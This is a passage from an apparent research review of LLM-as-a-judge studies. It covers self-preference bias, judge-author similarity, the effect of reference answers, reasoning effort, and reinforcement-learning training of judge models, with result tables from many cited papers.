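These error rates also determine which authors gain most when a judge filters their answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, verifier gain was highest for low- to medium-strength authors, because GPT-4o caught many of their errors and still accepted most of their correct answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and 2.5 after. Across whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker author and a stronger one.

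A strong model can also use fewer tokens judging a weaker model's answers than writing its own, with similar accuracy. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3 4B's answers were 95.4% correct after GPT-4o filtered them, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o's own answers. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge an answer and 482 to write one. But Qwen3 4B's answers were 93.8% correct without a judge, so the filtering added only 1.6 percentage points.

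Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as judges. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong authors, because neither judge helped much in those cases, with gains of about 0.1 at most. With the strongest author on the language-reasoning questions, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5 7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

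GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current judges would presumably catch errors that it missed, but the current models they judge also make fewer obvious errors. If the pattern still holds, a stronger judge helps least when checking the strongest models' answers.

### Judges and authors from the same family

One reason Qwen2.5 72B missed so many of Qwen3 32B's errors could be that both models come from the same developer. Lu and colleagues tested whether such relationships matter. They measured the solving ability of 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on nine tasks. Three tasks are generated puzzles (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic problem called 3SAT), and the rest are questions on mathematics, science, social science and common sense.

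The main judging results cover the 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Each judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

Verifier gain was largest when a model judged answers from other model families, smaller when it judged answers from other models in its own family, and smallest when it judged its own. Better solvers were more accurate judges in all three settings. But they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when those came from themselves or another model in their family, and a slightly smaller share when they came from other families. As a result, better solvers were more useful for checking other families' answers but no more useful for checking their own.

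To test whether resemblance is the cause, Lu and colleagues converted the answers of 12 models into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar each pair of models was. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answer's author resembled them more closely. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

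The models' strength could explain the apparent effect of similarity. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models are strong and write long chains of reasoning, so they may resemble each other and also make errors that are hard to spot. A second measure of similarity largely avoids this problem. It takes the probability that the judge would assign to the author's text and subtracts that author's average across all judges. This compares judges of the same author, so the author's strength can't explain the differences. Greater similarity was still associated with more false acceptances and, across families, with lower gains.

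### Reasoning training and spontaneous checking

Reasoning training widened the difference between self-judging and judging other families. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions. Solving accuracy improved by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. When judging their own answers, the trained models rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their gain from self-judging fell. Their gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

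The researchers attribute this to reasoning models already checking their work while solving. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise has little to gain from a second look. This would explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older base models, found more room for self-improvement.

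The keyword search is only indirect evidence, because "wait" can be a habit of style as well as the start of a real check. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. When a model judges its own answers, training changes the author as well as the judge. A more accurate author leaves less to gain, and its remaining errors are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. In the comparison across families, training improves the judge while the authors stay largely the same. The difference would therefore widen even if models treated their own answers like any others.

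The gain also depended on the task. Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks benefited most, and tasks that depend on recalling facts benefited less, in line with Song and colleagues' results on Sudoku and trivia. When the judge came from a different model family than the answering model, gains were larger on tasks that were easier for the answering model, even though those tasks leave less room for improvement. Gains from self-judging showed no such relationship.

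### Self-preference that a model deserves

A judge that accepts too many of its own wrong answers may be biased towards itself, or it may lack the ability to detect the errors. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, so a measure of self-preference has to take quality into account.

Chen and colleagues tested the 11 judges described earlier on questions with known answers. Judges with higher task accuracy chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. This preference was mostly justified. When Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time on MATH500, 89% on MMLU and 81% on the programming tasks.

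The case for a harmful bias rests on how often judges preferred their own answer when it was wrong and the other model's was right. The earlier figure of 86% for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 is less alarming than it looks, because it averages the rates against seven other models with equal weight. The rate was 100% against the five weakest, but this probably reflects few problems, since Qwen2.5 72B can't often have been wrong where one of them was right. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Llama 3.3 70B, a model of similar size, averaged only 34%.

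The default judges in this study answered with a single token, without reasoning first. Letting them reason before answering reduced the harmful preference on MATH500 from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning models built on the same base models preferred their own wrong answers even less, at 17% and 35% respectively.

### A control for questions the judge cannot answer

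A judge that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other models' answers to it too. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than the rival's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, the error doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Self-preference is how much more often the judge votes for its own answer than for the replacement.

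On this measure, most of the effect disappears. Across 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. On MATH500, the 11 judges had an average probability of 39% of voting for their own wrong answer, but only 2 percentage points of that remained after the control. Seven of the 11 scored below zero, meaning they were slightly more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for their own. On MMLU, the average fell from 49% to 7 percentage points, but seven judges still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

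Small and large models differ in a way the averages do not show. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a judge votes for its own wrong answer, followed by the part that remains after the control.

| Judge | MATH500 | Remainder | MMLU | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1 | −1.5 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 | −2.8 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
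| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1 | 12.4 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |

On MMLU, the remainder grows with each increase in size among the Qwen models and is largest for Llama 3.3 70B. On MATH500, only the two largest Qwen models kept a significant preference, and the estimate for the 72B model comes from just 20 examples because it rarely lost to a rival on these problems. The control therefore explains the preference better for weaker judges than for stronger ones.

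One objection is that a judge that re-solves the problem may reach its own wrong answer again, and so favour it over another model's different wrong answer without any bias. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but noisier results. They suggest that the preference on MMLU comes from a style of argument that models pick up in post-training.

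The control also weakens the case for using reasoning to reduce self-preference. With the control, reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some judges but increased it in others, including some Qwen models. The drop in self-preference that Chen and colleagues saw may mostly reflect better judging of difficult questions, regardless of who wrote the answers. That is still a practical improvement, because a wrong verdict is just as harmful when self-preference isn't the cause.

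In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble recognising its own mistakes. Its score fell by almost 20 points on pairs in which it had written both answers, so self-preference can't explain the drop. GPT-4o lost less than three points on the same pairs, so they were not much harder in general.

### Whether capable models are less biased

Self-preference is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because there is no answer key to check which answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equally rated ones, in both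 orders.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for pairs written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19% against 42%. Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. In their results, bias had no simple relationship with model size. Gemma 3 12B and 27B favoured themselves to a similar degree, while the largest Llama model disfavoured its own answers more than the smaller ones did. Bias fell by 31.5% on average when the most biased judges compared the answers on five separate qualities and the majority decided the result.

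However, the baseline does less than Yang and colleagues intend. They count how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders, and each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If that share is 80%, the baseline is 40%, whichever answers the judge picks.

This corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for style. If every judge preferred LongCat's style, LongCat would appear biased for agreeing with them. A score near zero can also mean that the content of the answers hardly affects the judge's verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B looks neutral, but it chose the same answer in both orders less than 2% of the time, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position.

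It is better to ask different judges about the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues did this with eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. The answer's quality doesn't affect the result, because every judge ranks the same text.

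All eight models, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric and shrank slightly when they were told who had written each answer. It was about half as large for simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Two of the judges were recent Claude models, so the low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study by Yang and colleagues may have more to do with how other models' answers are written than with a weaker tendency to favour its own.

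These results show that capable judges still favour their own work, but not that their rankings are wrong. A model that believes a treatment is best will recommend it as an author and reward it as a judge. If the belief is correct, the model should rank its own answer higher than its rivals do. Without a medical standard for the ranking, we can't tell whether a model favours its answer because the answer is better or because the model is biased. Either way, its verdict on its own answer is not an independent opinion, so there is good reason to use judges from several model families.

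### Style cues in verdicts

A judge may prefer its own answers partly because they share its style, and style can also affect its verdicts on other models' answers. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some judges gave high scores to long medical answers even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) could predict 70 to 75% of judges' verdicts even on mathematical solutions. They used simple features of the writing, such as how often each part of speech appears, which don't show whether the mathematics is right.

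Style can reveal which model wrote an answer, so that figure does not prove that judges decide by style. Suppose model A solves 80% of problems, model B solves 50%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is A 80% of the time. A program that recognised A's writing and always predicted a win for A would therefore match 80% of a perfect judge's verdicts on these pairs.

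However, Stephan and colleagues also found that judges tend to favour the stronger model even when its answer is wrong. This fits the low rejection rates for strong authors in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Orderly writing helps judges recognise correct answers when weak models are among the authors, but it helps little with a strong model, because its wrong answers are orderly too.

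## Experiments that supply the judge with missing knowledge

The judges in those experiments had no reference answer. When such a judge accepts a wrong answer, it may be unable to produce the right one, or it may be able to produce it but still compare the two badly. Giving the judge a reference answer helps separate these causes. If it then judges the same answers correctly, it could already compare them and lacked only the knowledge or solving ability to produce the right answer.

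### Questions a judge can and cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *No Free Labels* with 1,200 model answers that people had marked for correctness. Of these, 240 answer mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and 960 answer the 160 questions of BFF-Bench, a business and finance test that the team built with experts in those fields. Each BFF-Bench question took about an hour to create and has a reference answer written by hand. One asks how to account for a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1 and costs $21,000 in total. A solver has to know that accounting rules allow the cost of a low-value lease to be spread evenly over the term, and then calculate that the nine months to December cost $7,875.

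Six models answered the questions. On BFF-Bench, their accuracy ranged from 35% for Gemma 2 2B to 68% for GPT-4o. Three annotators checked each answer against the reference and marked it wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, they chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The table gives their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa.

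| Judge | Solved questions, no reference | Solved questions, human reference | Failed questions, no reference | Failed questions, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

If the right answer comes first in half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.78 means the judge chose correctly 89% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 means 65%. The human reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 89% to 96% on the questions it had solved, and from 65% to about 92% on those it had failed.

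Four of the five judges gained far more on the questions they had failed than on those they had solved, as we would expect if they had lacked the answer rather than the ability to compare responses. Yi gained about as much on the questions it had solved, so it was probably not using what it knew. Comparing responses also takes a separate skill, since Yi and Qwen remained well behind GPT-4o and Llama even with human references.

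Krumdick and colleagues call the link between solving a question and judging answers to it strong, whereas Lin and colleagues call it weak, but the effects may be about the same size. In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise tests, GPT-4o judging without a reference answer was 24 points more accurate on questions it had solved than on questions it had failed. Lin and colleagues' typical result on MMLU-Pro implies a gap of 23 points. The 24-point gap may be somewhat inflated, because some pairs on the failed questions contain GPT-4o's own wrong answer.

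The annotators saw the same references that the judges later received. If a reference left out an acceptable answer, the annotators and the judges could both have marked it wrong, and their agreement would have looked like accuracy. Experts checked each BFF-Bench reference at least twice, which reduces this risk.

A weaker judge with a good reference can outperform a stronger judge without one. When the judges marked answers one at a time, Qwen2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.54 on the questions it had solved and 0.56 on those it had failed. GPT-4o without a reference had 0.46 and 0.16, and it still trailed Qwen when given references it had written itself. In pairwise judging, Qwen had an advantage only on failed questions, since GPT-4o without a reference matched its kappa of 0.78 on solved ones.

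### Leniency without a reference

Marking answers one at a time also shows which way a judge errs when it doesn't know the answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (July 2026), Kranti and Vajjala tested judges in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it flipped up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments.

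These judges behave like the lenient judge in the theory section, which usually accepts an answer when it cannot work out its own. A reference gives the judge a basis for rejecting the answer. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on it where no references exist.

References also reduce apparent self-preference. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, but human references narrowed the difference. An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found no significant self-preference among judges that had references, and those judges could accurately mark answers to questions they had got wrong. Both results fit Roytburg and colleagues' finding that much apparent self-preference comes from questions the judge cannot answer.

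### Wrong and incomplete references

Model-written references are cheaper than human ones but often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of the GPT-4-written references that came with MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

One experiment tested what makes a reference useful by giving judges human references, GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct, wrong answers, or unrelated text. The confirmed GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as the human references, so correctness matters much more than who wrote the reference. Wrong references made judges reject many correct answers, but unrelated text did not. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none.

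*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that checked the arguments AI agents pass to software tools, such as the date in a booking request. The researchers took references that named the correct value and, to isolate its effect, replaced only that value with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, the four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

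But judges do not always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the right answers to factual questions with wrong names, and judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly, although most departures from wrong references were reasoning errors. The two swapping experiments may have produced different results because a judge may already know a fact such as a country's capital, but cannot already know which date a particular user asked for.

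A correct reference can still be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges comparing 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. Giving a judge a reference can therefore make it too strict instead of too lenient. The verdict is usually reliable when an answer matches the reference, but judging an answer that doesn't match may require knowledge the reference lacks.

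### References from a stronger model

A reference written by a stronger model can make a very simple judge accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which give a probability for each option without writing any text. They were right 66.6% to 84.6% of the time when they chose directly between two answers from JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 then wrote one short reference for each question, and the decision models judged whether each answer's final result agreed with it. With the reference, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. This is about level with GPT-5.6 (93.1%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7%), which reasoned before judging and had no reference.

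The models stayed the same, so gains in skill cannot explain the improvement. Kev-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench when given the correct answer. Scoring each answer separately against a checklist brought it only to 68.3%, so the change of format explains little of the improvement. Kev-4B mostly lacked the answer. A generative model of the same size reached 84% when it could think at length, which suggests that reasoning made up for the same deficiency.

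The method is also cheap when the judge can use one reference for many answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers with one reference and 16 calls to the decision model Jev cost about half a cent per question, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. On questions with a single right answer, Jev chose correctly 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 did so 91.2% of the time.

On RewardBench 2, where many prompts have no single right answer, the four most accurate decision models did worse when given a reference answer. DReX-Max fell from 87.0% to 81.8%, and Jev from 81.7% to 75.4%. Some weaker models improved.

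A judge given a reference answer only has to check whether a response matches it. In the re-solving model, the reference replaces the judge's chance p of solving the problem with the reference author's chance. If the author is always right, a judge that can match answers will look excellent even if it could not have solved any of the problems. High accuracy with a reference is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge work on unsolved problems, for which no one can supply a reference. It is also weak evidence that a model can judge arguments, since a flawed argument can still reach the reference answer.

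### Source documents, search and code

A judge has more work to do when it is given documents instead of a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges with and without the source material that an answer was supposed to follow, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not say. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious reply until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

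On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against sources, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges lacked information more than ability, because a judge can't use general knowledge to determine what a particular set of passages contains.

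Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full text. A small model trained to check whether one statement follows from another found about as many errors as the language model (92.7% against 91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. But the small model did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source, where the judge has to recognise the same claim in different words.

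References helped on questions with a single answer, but they could not replace the source when many answers were acceptable. On news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than when it had neither the summary nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. A good summary leaves out most of an article, so a judge that treats the summary as an answer key may flag true statements as errors.

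Missing information does more damage when a system acts on the judge's verdicts. In a test of instruction following by Kumar and colleagues, a model met 84% of constraints at first, but only 70% after revising its work using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Asking the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. Kumar and colleagues had predicted many of their effects from a theory of control systems, but only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the criterion set in advance, so their measurements are better evidence than the theory.

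A judge can also gather evidence itself. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that can search the web to check facts and run code to check programs and mathematics. If it considers none of the tools useful, it falls back on an ordinary judge's verdict. These tools can substitute for knowledge and calculation, but the judge still has to recognise which claims to check. A lenient judge that sees nothing wrong with an answer may never look for evidence against it.

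### Judges and examiners in law

Law is a harder test of whether missing knowledge explains bad judging, because a legal answer can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. A judge does fairly well when it has an official answer that settles the question. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), such a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted only 3% of the answers the raters had rejected, but it rejected 15% of the answers they had accepted, often because those answers were correct but not specific enough. The raters were two of the researchers, who didn't need specialist legal training because they had the official answers and the relevant documents.

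Written judgments are less suited to matching. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. No model passed the written part, and the model judges' marks often differed from the official committee's.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows the cause more clearly. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models marked the same 15 essays, using the same official answers and marking rules. On the ten essays answering two of the questions, three leading models agreed with one another as closely as the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement like kappa but handles several raters, was 0.75 for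 both groups.

On the third question, the examiners disagreed sharply about three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of ten, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave average marks of 5 or more, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. The three leading models had the relevant knowledge, since they named the missing section in every explanation they wrote for these essays, but neither they nor the examiners had a rule for how many marks to deduct for omitting it.

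Some weaker judges had trouble applying the rules they did have. GPT-5.4 Mini noted that the reasoning in the disputed essays was wrong or incomplete, but still gave them 7.5 or 8 because the conclusions were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

Eight of the judges had also taken the exam, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that exam skill does not predict judging. But they measured how much more closely a judge agreed with the two lenient examiners than with the strict one, not how well it judged. The three models with the best exam marks also have the highest published correlations with the examiners, averaged over all three: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.64) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.57). Across the eight models, this average correlates with the exam mark at about 0.7.

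With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to above 0.9, so the link could be due to chance. If the link is real, knowing the answer cannot explain it, because every judge had the official answer. Skill at legal reasoning or general capability could explain it.

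## Experiments that add reasoning or train the judge

Changing how long one model thinks is a cleaner test of what reasoning adds to judging than comparing different models, which can't isolate that effect. Many reasoning models have an effort setting for this. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three effort levels on JudgeBench, their set of paired right and wrong answers by GPT-4o. It judged 70.6% of the pairs correctly at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of pairs.

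| Category | Pairs | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 97 | 96 | 104 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 68 | 85 | 88 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Coding | 42 | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| All | 350 | 247 | 268 | 283 |

At high effort, o3-mini gave 36 more correct verdicts than at low effort, and 20 of them were on the reasoning problems. Knowledge questions make up almost half of the benchmark but account for only seven of the additional correct verdicts, presumably because thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. At high effort, o3-mini also got every coding pair right, which is surprising because all four of the older models that Tan and colleagues tested on both writing and judging code were worse at judging it.

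The extra thinking may have made o3-mini better at solving problems rather than at judging other models' work, since it had to write its own answer first.

### Small models with and without thinking

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in three small versions on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without thinking, then with thinking.

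| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

For the 4B model, thinking added 10.5 points on average and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points and used 8.2 times as much, because the model had to process all the examples for every verdict. Providing a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 6 points and used 1.4 times as much.

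Thinking also made the 4B model harder to distract. Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, added a false claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, or inserted an irrelevant remark about the assistant's volunteer work. They also had another model pad the worse answer. Across all the tests, the judge's consistency averaged about 85% without thinking and 91% with it. Consistency was lowest for the padded answers, at 74% without thinking and 83% with it.

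Two results in the table don't fit the general pattern. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so a model seems to need some minimum ability before thinking helps. On safety, the larger models gained much more from a rubric than from thinking. The rubric raised the 1.7B model from 71.6% to 84.5% and the 4B model from 84.2% to 95.3%. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on someone else's policy, which a model can't work out by thinking.

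### Where more thinking adds little

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking helped mostly in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge the gains were small, and sometimes thinking made the verdicts worse. In the individual cases the researchers read, thinking helped when the judge had to check steps, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge introduced considerations irrelevant to the question. They propose training a small program to decide which comparisons are worth the extra computation.

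A judge that has a reference answer does not always need to reason before giving a verdict. In *SLMJury*, 13 small models judged answers against a reference, once with a limit of 10 tokens and once with a limit of 8,192. Eight of the 13 were more accurate with the shorter limit on mathematics, and eight were more accurate with the longer limit on questions of common sense and truthfulness.

The largest change was on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3 4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. *SLMJury* attributes this to the difficulty of the puzzles, which is odd because the judge already has the right option. Perhaps the judge needed the space to work out which option the answer had chosen. The short prompt also included an instruction to look only at the final answer, so the prompts differed in more than length.

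Results for newer models are also mixed. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges 200 olympiad proofs along with reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84% of them at both its default setting and high effort, though high effort cost four times as much. But the open model GPT-OSS-120B benefited a lot from more effort. At its highest setting it averaged 85.1% over four runs, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 85.5% in a single run, at about a hundredth of the cost. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out, since an earlier study without references had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

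*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-5.6 generally became better judges of computer-using AI agents with more reasoning effort, though a little reasoning was sometimes worse than none. But their judgments of whether a subgoal was feasible usually became less accurate, and for the two larger versions, accuracy kept falling as they reasoned more. The researchers suspect that long reasoning leads a judge to overestimate what is possible.

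Sometimes the way the task is divided matters more than the reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies judges that look for omissions in clinical notes. A two-stage procedure did better than asking for one overall verdict, but its checking stage had also used more reasoning. When the researchers repeated the test on the same 38 pairs of notes with reasoning turned off, the advantage remained. Reasoning did affect how the judge used its scale. In a small pilot without reasoning, the judge marked 147 facts as fully present, three as absent and none as "partial", the middle label, which it did use with medium reasoning effort.

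### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

More thinking only draws on abilities a model already has, whereas training can change them. Most early trained judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example verdicts from people or from a stronger model. In 2025 several groups turned to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own judgments and a program rewards the correct ones. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way:

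1. They took 17,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots and 5,000 mathematics problems.
2. They built a pair of answers for each, so that the better one was known in advance. For mathematics, the worse answer has the wrong result. For a chat request, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, which makes a fluent reply to the wrong question.
3. The judge read each pair in both orders, and each time wrote several judgments, with its reasoning followed by a verdict.
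4. A program gave each judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. In one variant, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders.
5. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared the judgments with one another and made the better ones more likely.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each judgment's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight judgments are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, every weight is zero, so the training data has to be hard enough that the judge gets some of it wrong.

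The reward depends only on the verdict, and the model learns on its own how to reason toward it. J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, compare the candidates with it and then check them again, in about 500 tokens. This is close to the re-solving judge described in the theory section, so J1 may have partly learned to use its problem-solving ability when it judges.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The judge scores two answers from 1 to 10 and gets 1 point if its reply is correctly formatted. It gets 2 more for ranking the answers as the reference scores do, and loses 1.5 for any other ranking. It gets another point if both scores match the reference exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by no more than 2 in total. A correct ranking with a margin at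 least as wide as the reference's adds 0.2. If the reference scores are 8 and 5, a judge that gives 9 and 5 gets 3.8 points, and one that gives 5 and 8 gets −0.5.

GPT-4 had supplied the training labels, but the judges also improved on a separate test with human labels. Agreement with people was 64.0% for the plain 7B model, 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (78.7%). A small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged and lowered the F1 score from 75.1 to 71.3.

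To find out whether judging depends on reasoning, Chen and colleagues divided the human-labelled test into five domains and estimated the share of items in each that needed reasoning to judge. Supervised fine-tuning helped least in the domains where this share was highest. Reinforcement learning had its largest advantage over fine-tuning in the same domains, and the advantage grew by about 2 points of F1 for every 10 percentage points added to the share. These two trends partly reflect the same fact, because there was more room to improve on fine-tuning where it had achieved little. Five domains of 100 to 200 items each are also very few data points for fitting a line.

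### Accuracy and consistency

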